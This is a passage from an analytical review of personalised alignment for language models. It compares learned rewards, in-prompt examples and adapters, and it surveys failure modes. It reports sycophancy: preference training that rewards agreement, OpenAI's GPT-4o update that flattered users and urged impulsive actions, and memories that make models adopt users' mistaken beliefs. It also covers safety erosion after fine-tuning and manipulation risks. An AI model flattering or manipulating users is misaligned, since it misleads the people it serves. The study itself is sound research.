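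An operator can also combine the two methods. Averaged over seven tasks in the OPPU experiments, an adapter with retrieval scored 1.93% better than an adapter alone and 2.48% better than retrieval alone. But on product ratings, adding four retrieved reviews to a private adapter raised the average error from 0.179 stars to 0.223, about the same as with no personalisation.

Another option is to choose a method for each request. Deng trained a small classifier to tell from a question's wording whether its subject appeared in the user's history, and it was right 89% of the time. That is surprisingly high, because the wording alone shouldn't reveal what a person has said. A model wrote the questions, and the classifier may have learned how that model phrases each kind. Sorting Maya's requests into drafting and questions should be easier, since she usually says which one she wants.

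## Does a learned reward beat showing the model a user's past choices?

Suppose Maya's assistant has recorded 50 of her choices between answers. The operator can train a reward model on them and use it to steer later answers, or put a few of them in the prompt and let the language model infer what she likes. Prompting is much easier because it needs no training and can use each new choice as soon as she makes it.

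Two studies from 2025 reached opposite conclusions about whether a learned reward works better than showing the model a user's past choices. In February, Dong and colleagues found that personal reward models predicted users' choices best, while a model that saw past choices in its prompt did no better than chance. In December, Rezk, Pan and colleagues advised practitioners in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* to use examples in the prompt instead of the published reward methods, at least with language models of 3 billion parameters or more.

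### Picking the preferred answer

Dong and colleagues tested eight methods on the simulated users of P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM and on real annotators from TL;DR. Each method had to predict which of two finished answers a user preferred. The reward models they trained used Llama-2-7B. For the prompting method, the system retrieved the three past choices with the most similar questions and asked a language model for a prediction. These are the accuracies of six of the methods with the most training data:

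| | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three past choices in the prompt | 51% | 49% | 48% |
| Existing reward model, no further training | 62% | 65% | 51% |
| Pooled reward model | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| Group Preference Optimization (GPO) | 81% | 59% | 51% |
| Separate reward model for each user | 86% | 62% | 80% |
| Shared reward model with user embeddings | 88% | 68% | 86% |

The method in the last row comes from P-RLHF. It scored highest on all three datasets, but its lead was large only on the simulated users. On TL;DR, it scored three points higher than an existing reward model that had not been trained on these annotators' choices, and every other personalised method scored below that model. With 1,000 training choices, all the trained methods scored between 50% and 60% on TL;DR, so the operator would have done better not to train at all.

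The method that won on average predicted only 57% of choices for the one user in PersonalLLM who usually disagrees with the majority, compared with 60% for the prompt, 71% for a separate reward model and 81% for GPO.

Dong and colleagues attribute the prompt's poor results to the limits of a 7-billion-parameter model. That seems right, because GPO, which trains an added network to read past choices, reached 81% on PersonalLLM. So the choices contained useful information, even if the untrained model couldn't use it.

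### From ranking answers to writing them

Maya needs a system that writes a good answer, not just one that picks between two finished answers. Rezk and colleagues examined how well the ability to pick answers predicts the ability to write them. They fitted several kinds of reward to users from TL;DR, PRISM and a new dataset, Pref-LaMP. They applied these rewards through reward-guided decoding to avoid training a language model for each user.

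Their first measure, reward accuracy, is the one Dong and colleagues used. It is the share of held-out choices for which the reward model gives the user's pick the higher score. Their second measure, policy accuracy, is the same share, but with the score that actually steers the writing, in which w is the weight of the reward:

score(y) = Σ_t [log-probability of token t + w × reward for token t]

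These two measures can disagree. Suppose Maya asks why Mr Cole's dose is lower, and prefers the answer that gives the reason. These are invented totals for the two answers:

| | Log-probability | Reward | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | −8 | 1 | −7 | −5 |
| Answer with the reason | −20 | 6 | −14 | −2 |

The reward model correctly scores the longer answer higher for Maya. But a longer text usually has a lower total log-probability, so the combined score is higher for the short answer until w passes 2.4. The example therefore counts as a success for reward accuracy but, at w = 1, as a failure for policy accuracy.

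Rezk and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare how reward accuracy and policy accuracy rank the methods. τ is the share of method pairs that the two measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. On TL;DR, it was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. An operator who chose between two methods by reward accuracy would therefore get the one with the higher policy accuracy between 54% and 66% of the time. These values are rough because only eight methods have both figures, but a strong relationship would probably have shown up.

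One method with a small separate network for each user had a reward accuracy of 77% but a policy accuracy of only 50% to 55%. Without the reward, the language model had a policy accuracy of 62% to 65%, so the reward made its ranking worse. LoRE, which gives each user personal weights on shared base rewards as PReF does, had a reward accuracy of 83% and a policy accuracy of 81%. High reward accuracy can therefore carry over to policy accuracy, at least for a simple taste in summaries.

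On PRISM, none of the personal rewards beat the pooled one. In the main test, which used one choice from each of 139 new users, the pooled reward was right 77.9% of the time and the best personal reward 74.3%. On all the new users' test choices, the figures were 64.5% and 62.7%.

### Pref-LaMP

Policy accuracy is still measured on answers that already exist. To test the text a model generates, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from the LaMP task of titling scholarly papers. For each abstract, the "preferred" answer is the title the author gave the paper, and the "rejected" answer is the title of another paper with a similar abstract. They first used rejected titles written by a language model, but simple classifiers could recognise those from traces of the model's style.

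The test covered 126 new authors with about 49 such pairs each. The system either fitted a reward to an author's pairs or put eight of them in the prompt, and then wrote a title for a new abstract. The score is ROUGE-1 against the author's real title, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Size of the language model | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
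| Pooled reward | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Best personal reward | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 46.0 |
| Eight random examples in the prompt | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Eight retrieved examples in the prompt | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

At 7 billion parameters, retrieved examples raised the score by 3.4 points, while the best personal reward raised it by 0.5. At half a billion parameters, the personal reward did better than the examples, which made the titles slightly worse than no personalisation. Small Gemma models also wrote worse when given a user's texts. For the larger models, using more than eight examples improved the score further.

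The second and third rows are almost identical. At 7B, the pooled reward scored 45.96 and the best personal reward 45.97, so the half-point gain had nothing to do with the individual author.

More accurate ranking did not lead to better titles either. A variant of the pooled reward, which averages over all tokens, had the highest policy accuracy of any method at 7B, at 78%, but its titles scored 38.9, well below those of the unguided model. Across methods, the correlations of reward accuracy and policy accuracy with ROUGE-1 were all slightly negative.

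### Does this settle the matter?

In Pref-LaMP, the "preferred" title is the one a researcher wrote. Nobody judged it against the other title, which the researcher may never have seen. ROUGE-1 then measures how closely a new title resembles the researcher's, and the prompt contains eight of that researcher's titles to copy from. Because this tests imitation, the result belongs with the earlier evidence that retrieved records help a model write like the user. It would be a good reason to retrieve Maya's notes when she wants a draft, but it can't show which method would give her answers she likes.

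The pairs are also weak training data for a reward. The rejected title belongs to a different paper, so a model can pick the right one by checking which title fits the abstract, without any information about the author. That would explain why the pooled reward and the best personal reward were both 85% accurate. A reward trained on such pairs mostly learns to match titles to abstracts, which a capable language model can already do.

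All the evidence for putting examples in the prompt comes from this dataset. Rezk and colleagues report no results for that method on TL;DR or PRISM, where real people judged the answers.

The comparison across sizes also puts the learned rewards at some disadvantage. The language model grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, but the reward model stayed at 0.5 billion. A larger language model can interpret the examples better, while the reward model's estimate of the user's taste never improved. The crossover at 3 billion parameters may therefore partly reflect the reward model's fixed size. Dong and colleagues used reward models with 7 billion parameters.

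Training the language model itself on a user's choices might also work better than steering it token by token. Guided decoding needs a reward for unfinished sentences, which Rezk and colleagues acknowledge is a known source of error. They did include one method that trains the language model, P-DPO, but its results are identical at all four model sizes to the second decimal place, including the error margins, with a ROUGE-1 of 40.65. Models of different sizes would not produce identical results, so this is probably one result copied into four tables. If it belongs to the smallest model, P-DPO did slightly better there than retrieved examples, which scored 39.95. P-DPO's performance at 7B is unknown. The study also leaves out best-of-N sampling, which Rezk and colleagues consider too slow for this purpose.

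These objections weaken the recommendation to abandon learned rewards much more than they weaken the finding that reward accuracy poorly predicts what a system will write.

### Judging answers with the reward that produced them

Rezk and colleagues suggest that published reward methods seemed to work well because a common test uses the same reward model to guide the writing and then to score the result. When they repeated this test on Pref-LaMP, two pooled rewards scored their own guided titles above the unguided ones at least 99.8% of the time at every model size. For the personal rewards, the rate ranged from about 50% for VPL to 96% or 97% for a variant of LoRE. Yet at 7B, GenARM, one of the two pooled rewards, had a ROUGE-1 of 45.2, slightly below the unguided model's 45.5.

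This test almost guarantees a high score. Suppose Maya picks answers that give reasons, and the reward model has wrongly learned to reward the word "because". Guided decoding will put "because" everywhere, and the reward model will score the result very highly, while Maya will just see clumsy sentences. The test shows that decoding can raise the reward, but not that the reward matches her preferences. Held-out choices avoid this problem because the reward model played no part in writing those answers.

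Using a different language model as the judge is better, but it can have some of the same bias. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) asked five language models both to write personalised answers and to judge them. The models that most often mentioned facts about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", also tended to rate such phrases most highly. The rank correlation was 0.90, though across only five models. Human judges were nearly indifferent to these phrases.

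### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Dong and colleagues tested how well the methods predict a user's choice, while Rezk and colleagues' main evidence comes from writing titles. Their data also favoured different methods. In the first study, the reward models were trained on up to 100,000 choices by users who also appeared in the test. In the second, they had to adapt to new users with about 15 to 100 choices each.

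The models that read the examples differed too. Llama-2 dates from 2023 and was given three examples, while Rezk and colleagues gave eight to Qwen2.5, a newer family. Even at ranking, Qwen2.5-7B with eight random examples did well above chance, giving the author's own title a higher average log-probability than the rejected one 75% of the time. Some of that must come from matching titles to abstracts, so it doesn't prove that the model had learned about the author from the examples.

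This suggests that showing the model Maya's past choices is safer while she has made only a few dozen, and that a learned reward has a better chance of beating that once she has made thousands. But neither study tested both methods with a modern language model on real people's judgements, with enough data for each.

### How well do reward models predict real judgements?

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that no existing reward model could pick the right answer more than 76% of the time. Their benchmark contains 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, each from a different user. For each question, LaMP-QA also lists the points an answer should cover for that user. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and another that avoided them. Five annotators and a final checker then rated the answers and sent faulty ones back for rewriting.

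The best result, 75.9% on lifestyle questions, also came from Gemini 3 Flash. On the same questions, GPT-5.1 scored 70.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70.7%. These scores don't measure how well the models understand individuals, because in the main test the models saw only the question and the two answers, with no information about the user. Any score above 50% must therefore come from preferences the user shares with other people, or from differences in the general quality of the answers. The answers did differ in quality, since annotators rated the rejected ones 0.3 to 0.7 points lower out of 5 on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness.

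When Gemini 3 Flash had the list of points as well as the user's profile, it picked the right answer 98% to 99% of the time, so the hard part is working out a person's criteria rather than applying them. When Ma and colleagues gave reward models ten of the user's past questions, accuracy usually fell. When a separately trained model first turned those questions into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often rose above the original level.

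We can't use the benchmark to compare a learned reward with examples of past choices, because it has only one question per user and no earlier choices. The users also didn't judge the answers, and they might well have preferred an answer that missed some of the listed points.

Ma and colleagues also checked whether accuracy on their benchmark predicts the quality of what a system writes. They used six reward models to select the best of 16 answers by a small language model, and separately to train that model. A larger model then judged the answers against the users' lists. The reward model that scored highest on the benchmark also produced the best answers, but the rank correlation over all six was only 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training. With six models, correlations of that size easily arise by chance. The reward model that scored lowest on the benchmark produced the second-best answers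 in both tests. Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor of results in practice, but these results seem to support Rezk and colleagues' warning more than that claim.

*Re-Centering Humans* started from real conversations, mostly with 47 people in the public WildChat collection. Zhang and colleagues divided personalisation into three steps and had people check each one:

1. A model extracts lasting facts about the user from past conversations.
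2. It decides which of these facts should affect the answer to a new request.
3. It writes an answer that uses them.

At the second step, each human judge marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while language models marked 40% to 60%. A small model trained on the human judgements was right about 61% of the facts it marked as relevant, compared with 27% before training and at most 37% for much larger models given only instructions. None of these models had examples of human judgements in the prompt, so the results suggest that training on judgements helps, but they don't test whether it works better than showing them in the prompt.

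At the third step, the judges compared a personalised answer with a generic one on a five-point scale. They rated 54.6% of the personalised answers as no better than the generic ones. Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on these ratings, but the models' predictions correlated with the human ratings at only about 0.3. The best language models acting as judges reached nearly 0.4.

The reward models' correlation of 0.3 with the judges' ratings is fairly close to what another human would achieve. The judges' own ratings had a correlation of only 0.325 with each other, so a single judge would reach an estimated correlation of about 0.4 with the average of the other two. However, the judges were three hired annotators who rated answers meant for strangers, using a list of facts about them. Much of their disagreement may reflect different guesses about what somebody else would want.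 Zhang and colleagues themselves say that the person the answer is for should ideally be the judge.

Language models are still bad at predicting users' own judgements. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) asked researchers to assess the output of a system that writes personalised research reports. Four language models then tried to predict whether a user had liked or disliked each item, given material such as the user's papers and six worked examples. The test included two liked items for every disliked one, so always predicting "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. The four models did no better than a fixed guess like this.

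A learned reward did clearly better in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the study in which people compared answers to their own ChatGPT questions with and without their memories. Its reward model scores each pair of answers on about a dozen features, such as length, number of headings and whether assumptions about the user are justified, and learns the weight of each feature from people's choices. It correctly predicted 72.8% of clear preferences among people whose choices were not used in training. A language model that saw the same memories scored 58.1%, or 59.6% when also given a list of the features. Always choosing the answer without memories would score 55.0%.

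This is good evidence that a model can learn something from people's choices that it can't learn from instructions alone. But the weights are the same for everybody, so the reward reflects what this group tends to like rather than how one person's tastes differ from the others'. The two largest weights favour more headings and longer answers. The researchers note that 72.8% is close to the rate at which participants repeated their strong preferences, but by the earlier estimate, a perfect model could predict about 85% of those preferences.

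### What a decisive comparison would need

*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) is the nearest thing to a full test so far. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 research ideas, five for each of 400 requests. Gu, Lin and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter reward model on each researcher's ratings, then used it to train an 8-billion-parameter language model for that researcher. Another model took points off for ideas that were unoriginal, impractical or unfaithful to earlier work. The two researchers then compared new ideas from their own model with ideas from GPT-4.1, without knowing which was which.

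They preferred their own model's ideas in 19 and 17 of 30 comparisons, or 36 of 60 in total. Random choices would produce a total at least that high about 8% of the time. GPT-4.1 also had no access to their ratings, so the test doesn't show whether a few rated examples in its prompt would have worked just as well.

It is also unclear how much of the result was personal. The first researcher's reward model predicted that researcher's preferences 76.6% of the time, and the second researcher's model predicted them 74.7% of the time. The second researcher's own model predicted that researcher's preferences 80.0% of the time, and the first researcher's model predicted them 74.6% of the time. Most of what the models learned therefore applied to both people. Gu and colleagues did test whether judges prefer a language model trained for them to one trained for another judge. The judges did in all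 six combinations, but they were themselves language models.

In 60 of 76 comparisons, one of those simulated judges preferred the trained model's ideas to the best of eight from the untrained model, as selected by the same reward. This result gives a hint about Rezk and colleagues' missing comparison. Training on a reward may achieve more than using it only to select outputs.

*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) isolates the effect of the method better because it gives reward models the same past choices either in the input, as examples or a summary, or as data for fitting parameters to the user. But it uses simulated users and models of about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, and it tests the models only on choosing between two existing answers.

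Combining the best parts of these designs would give a proper answer. It would take the following steps:

1. Ask each participant to choose between pairs of answers to their own questions.
2. Give every method those same choices and the same language model. One version gets examples in its prompt, another uses a learned reward to guide or select its answers, and a third trains on the choices.
3. Add a version of each method that uses another participant's choices, to separate personal taste from what most people like.
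4. Have the participants compare new answers to new questions, without knowing which method wrote which.
5. Repeat some comparisons on another day to measure how consistent each person is.

The test of PReF on volunteers compared the adapted answers with those of ordinary GPT-4o. Adding a comparison with GPT-4o given the same 15 choices in its prompt would have made it a direct test of whether a learned reward beats showing the model those choices.

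Such a study would need to be fairly large, because people's judgements are inconsistent. Suppose participants prefer one method's answer 60% of the time, and pick the answer they prefer in 80% of comparisons. The better method then wins only 56% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). Detecting that difference reliably takes about 540 comparisons, or 18 each from 30 people. The study would also have to repeat the test with different numbers of past choices. Ten choices fit easily into a prompt but give a reward model very little to learn from. With 1,000, a reward model can train on all of them, but the prompt may only have room for some.

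## What can go wrong with each approach?

Suppose Maya believes that a patient who falls without a visible injury needs no further checks. This is wrong for someone on a blood thinner, like Mr Hale, but each approach can lead an assistant to agree with her. Preference learning can do this if she tends to pick answers that agree with her, prompting can do it if the system has stored her belief as a memory, and adaptation can do it if she assumes the belief is true in her notes.

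### Rewarding agreement

Preference learning can turn a user's slight liking for agreement into an assistant that almost never contradicts her. Suppose Maya chooses between pairs of answers that differ only in whether they agree with her, and picks the agreeing one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreement then adds ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, to an answer's reward. If the original model agrees with her half the time, the formula for the best possible model gives 60% agreement with β = 1 and 98% with β = 0.1.

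Something similar happened at OpenAI in April 2025, though with feedback pooled across users rather than personal rewards. An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

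OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. The update also added fresher data and changed how the model used memory. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Before the release, automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. A trial that measured users' approval was unlikely to catch the problem, because the training had partly optimised for approval.

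Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because he doubts that anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong. His view seems too strict for thumbs-down data, since OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

OpenAI pointed out in its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that one default can't suit 500 million weekly users. A personal reward would spare people who dislike flattery, but it would give the most flattery to those who reward it most, and they may be the people it harms most. The flattery would also be harder to notice. Everybody received the same GPT-4o, so users could compare examples in public. With a personal reward, only Maya would see her assistant drift towards flattery, and she would probably like the change.

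### What preference training does to safety

Safety training trains a model to give some answers that users may not want, such as refusals. Further training on a user's choices changes the same parameters, and those choices may contain nothing that would preserve that behaviour.

Dong and colleagues measured this side effect on reward models. They started with one that was already good at judging safety and reasoning, and fine-tuned it on users' choices, either separately for each user or pooled. They then ran RewardBench, a test in which the model has to give the better of two answers the higher score. The results, as percentages correct:

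| | Safety | Reasoning | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 92 | 84 | 96 |
| TL;DR, separate models | 93 | 84 | 97 |
| TL;DR, pooled | 87 | 83 | 95 |
| PersonalLLM, separate models | 88 | 83 | 94 |
| PersonalLLM, pooled | 83 | 75 | 91 |
| P-SOUPS, separate models | 82 | 77 | 76 |
| P-SOUPS, pooled | 70 | 58 | 65 |

The paper calls these losses a "personalization tax" and reports declines of up to 20% on safety and reasoning tests. But in the detailed results, the separate models lost 20 points in ordinary chat and only 10 on safety and 7 on reasoning. The pooled models, which had no information about individual users, lost more on every dataset, so personalisation itself can't be the cause.

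The size of the loss seems to depend on the data. TL;DR's annotators mostly agree, and separate models trained on their choices lost nothing. The choices in P-SOUPS contradict each other, so no pooled model can satisfy them all. The pooled model trained on them forgot a good deal and learned nothing useful, whereas the separate models at least had a consistent target.

These scores measure how reward models rate answers, not what a language model would write. The penalty for moving away from the original model would probably preserve some of its caution. Still, an operator who trains an assistant with such a reward model can no longer rely on it to score safe answers higher.

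### Memories that make a model agree

Personalised prompting leaves the model's parameters and safety training unchanged. The risk is that the model treats information about the user as evidence about the world.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested this with 598 questions on science, medicine and morals. For each question they generated a conversation in which a user expressed a mistaken belief to an assistant. They later asked the question itself, with the whole conversation in the prompt or with only the memories that one of three commercial systems had extracted from it. Their measure of sycophancy takes the questions a model gets right without any context, and counts how often it switches to the user's wrong answer. For GPT-5.2 the rates were:

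| In the prompt | Science and medicine | Morals |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The other four models also became more sycophantic with memories. On the moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's sycophancy rate rose from 1.6% with the whole conversation to 40.2% with Mem0.

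Most of the harm seems to come from the extraction step, which tends to save what the user said and drop the assistant's reply. In Maya's case, the system might store "believes falls without injury need no follow-up" and lose the explanation about blood thinners that followed. With Mem0, the rate on the moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). It fell to 6.9% when the user accepted the criticism, because the user had then stated the correction.

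That makes the problem fairly easy to reduce. Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's extracted memories with summaries that covered both speakers, and sycophancy on the moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%. Recall of facts from long conversations improved slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%. A warning that memories may contain misconceptions lowered sycophancy only to 26.5%, and recall fell by a percentage point. The summaries can't reconcile new information with old, so they would probably get worse as a history grows.

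The conversations in that study were artificial. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations from 38 students, who each sent a study chatbot about 90 queries over two weeks. The models then answered ten requests for personal advice, adapted from Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

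| | No context | Change with the whole history | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

Here too, a short profile did more harm than the full conversations, perhaps partly because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. GPT 5.1, however, showed no significant change with either kind of context. Llama 4 Scout became more sycophantic with a user's history but not with a profile. It also became more sycophantic after conversations unrelated to the user, so a long prompt can be enough to affect some models.

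In a third test, *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report much more sycophancy, with a median failure rate of about 98% across 18 models. They had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a failure if any one of three answers was sycophantic. With the memories removed, five of the models still failed on about 30% of the same questions. The difference is good evidence that memories cause sycophancy, but the 98% figure doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

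*PersistBench* also measures how often models bring a memory from one part of a user's life into an unrelated answer. The median across models was 53%, ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a Qwen3 model. Pulipaka and colleagues tried to reduce both these intrusions and sycophancy by including only memories similar enough to the question. Their strictest setting cut intrusions from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%, so this setting nearly turned memory off.

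A system therefore has to judge how each memory should affect its answer, which *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests. The assistant should use Maya's preference for answers with reasons when it explains the risk to Mr Hale, but it shouldn't let her belief about falls influence whether it mentions the risk.

### Facts and stereotypes

Personal context can make answers less accurate even when the user hasn't expressed a mistaken belief about the subject. In a simulation from *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), small language models played students who didn't know the answer to a factual question and asked a larger model to teach them. When the teacher had a user's history in its prompt, the students' final answers were on average 10.5% less accurate. Real students might notice a strange answer and check it, so the effect on people could be smaller.

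Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, gave 15 models a test of emotional understanding. One question asks what Kevin is most likely to feel when he unexpectedly gets a promotion. The answer is joy, whoever the user is. The researchers added profiles of either advantaged or disadvantaged users to the prompt. These are some of the scores:

| | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
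|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9% | 64.9% | 62.2% |

Most of the models scored lower when given a user profile, and several did worse for disadvantaged users. In two of these three models, the gap between disadvantaged and other users is much smaller than the drop from adding any profile. Irrelevant information seems to distract the models more than it biases them. The test has only 33 questions, so the pattern matters more than the exact scores.

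A profile that states someone's age or religion may also be a poor stand-in for real use, where the model must infer these traits from conversation. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared several ways of signalling who the user is. Conversations written by people produced significant differences between groups in nine combinations of model, task and trait. At least one other kind of signal produced the same differences in only two of those nine. An operator who tests for bias with one-line descriptions could therefore miss bias that users encounter, or find bias that doesn't occur in real use.

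### Harmless data and adapters

Training an adapter on Maya's notes could weaken the model's safety behaviour, even though the notes contain no refusals or dangerous requests, for the same reason that preference training can. Dong and colleagues used LoRA to train reward models on the P-SOUPS choices, which are nearly all about style, and the models became worse at judging safety.

This is indirect evidence about adapters that write text. The tests of OPPU, PLoRA and LINEUP measured only imitation, not whether a model still refuses what it should. But a small training run can have side effects on a model that writes. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 500 preference pairs that taught them to ignore irrelevant profiles. Bias fell and general knowledge improved, but scores for following instructions dropped from 59.5% to 55.4% in one model and from 60.9% to 58.8% in the other.

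As precautions, an operator can mix examples of proper refusals into the training data, stop training early, and use the adapter only for drafting. It can also test each adapter on requests that the original model refuses and discard any adapter that complies. With a million private adapters, this means a million automated tests. A shared bank like LINEUP's is easier to check because most of what could go wrong is in parameters that everyone uses.

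Adapters can reproduce a user's mistaken beliefs too. If Maya's notes on falls never mention follow-up, an adapter trained on them will learn to leave it out, and nobody can correct the omission by editing a line in a profile.

### What each approach stores, and what can leak

Maya's data is also about her patients, who never agreed to any of this. What happens to one of her notes depends on what the operator has turned it into:

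| What the operator keeps | Can Maya read it? | How to remove one note | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and written profiles | Yes, if the service shows them | Delete the note and any summary that repeats it | The text itself |
| A user embedding | No | Compute it again from the remaining records | Her traits and, from a detailed one, perhaps some of the text |
| A private adapter | No | Train it again without the note | Facts and phrases it has memorised |
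| Choices between answers | Yes, if the service shows them | Delete the choice and fit her reward again | Her questions, tastes and beliefs |

Personal information stored as text is the easiest to inspect. A survey in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) took ordinary users through opening ChatGPT's memory, copying it and switching it off. It also asked whether they had known the feature existed. Such controls are of little use to people who don't know about them. Text is also the easiest to expose, because whoever runs the model receives it with every request.

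Turning the profile into numbers protects it less than it seems to. Salemi and Zamani (2026), in *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation*, point out that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct some or all of a profile from an encoded version. Reconstruction may not be necessary, because anyone who holds a working encoding can question a model that uses it and learn about the user from the answers. The same applies to a private adapter. Deng's adapters recognised many facts from their users' histories, so a stranger with Maya's adapter could ask it about Mr Hale. How much an encoding can reveal depends on its size. LINEUP's eight numbers per user can't contain a note, though they might still show whom Maya resembles.

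Deleting a user's data is harder when users share parts of the system. An operator can throw away Maya's private adapter and train a new one. But if the operator also used her notes to train a hypernetwork or a bank of shared adapters, removing their influence could mean retraining that part for everybody. The designs that need the least storage and are easiest to test for safety are therefore the ones that make deletion hardest.

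Keeping the profile on the user's own device avoids some of these problems, but a phone can run only a small model. Salemi and Zamani's method, P³, splits the work between two models:

1. A large model on the server sees only the user's question and drafts the next ten tokens of the answer.
2. A small model on the device reads the question together with relevant records from the profile, and checks each token. It accepts a token if it considers it at least a twentieth as probable as its own first choice.
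3. At the first token it rejects, the small model puts in its own choice and discards the rest of the draft. The server continues from there.

The device removes things like phone numbers and email addresses from what it sends back. The small model chooses about 9% of the tokens.

On LaMP-QA, with another model scoring the answers, the results were:

| | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model on the device, with the profile | 0.395 | 0.535 |
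| Large model on the server, no profile | 0.424 | 0.546 |
| P³ | 0.462 | 0.587 |
| Large model on the server, with the profile | 0.492 | 0.640 |

Salemi and Zamani report that P³ achieves at least 90% of the quality obtained by sending the whole profile to the server. However, the models reach most of that quality without personalisation. P³ keeps 56% of the improvement that the profile brings with Qwen and 43% with Gemma.

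The P³ paper measured leakage by having a language model guess which of five similar profiles belonged to the person who had asked a question. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The model was right 22.5% of the time when it saw the question and an answer written without the profile, and 24% of the time with P³. P³ also raised the model's accuracy at guessing attributes such as occupation or religion by 3.5 points.

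These attacks used the finished answer, but P³ also shows the server which of its tokens the device rejected, and that could reveal more. The method can't hide a private fact that the answer needs. If Maya's phone adds "on apixaban" to the handover note, the filter for phone numbers won't catch it, and it is sent to the server. P³ also needs a server that can continue from a half-finished answer, which current interfaces to models like GPT and Gemini don't properly support.

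### Where should the limits be?

Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the work on PRISM, and several colleagues set out the benefits, risks and possible bounds of personalised alignment in 2024. Gârbacea argues for personalisation within fixed bounds. Under this proposal, style, tone, length and level of expertise may vary freely, but value-laden and emotionally charged subjects need safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has inferred. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and the protection of other people stay the same for everyone.

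The scheme is sensible, but the first group is hard to separate from the last. Maya's preference for short notes is no longer just a matter of style if the shortest note leaves out the apixaban. Training on choices about style can also change judgements of safety, as it did with P-SOUPS. An operator therefore has to decide which behaviour may vary and test whether everything else has stayed the same. Gârbacea calls for such tests, by teams that try to push a personalised system into harmful behaviour.

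Critics worry about filter bubbles, in which people mostly meet views they already hold. Jain and colleagues found some evidence for this when they asked participants to rate explanations of political topics that models had written with and without the participants' conversation history. The history alone made no significant difference. But when a model had correctly inferred someone's politics, its explanations moved closer to that person's views by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

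Gârbacea replies that pooled training narrows opinion too. She cites a finding that extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. She also notes that many people don't want to live in a bubble, and a system could learn that preference too. Users would probably have to state it explicitly, because someone who wants to hear other views in general may still pick the agreeable answer each time, and a reward model would learn from those picks.

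Manipulation is the more serious objection. A system that knows a person's values and weaknesses could choose the argument most likely to work on them, and over time it could shift their preferences towards whatever suits the system's owner. Gârbacea answers that holding everyone to the majority's preferences is also manipulation, and that we should ask how to influence people responsibly. She shows that a pooled model isn't neutral, but not that the two dangers are equal. Outsiders can test a shared model for manipulation because it treats everyone the same way, but they would need Maya's profile to test her assistant.

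She proposes independent audits and the right to get an explanation, correct or delete learned preferences, and opt out altogether. Privacy makes the audits harder, because keeping Maya's profile on her phone leaves an auditor less to examine as well as giving a company less information to manipulate her with.
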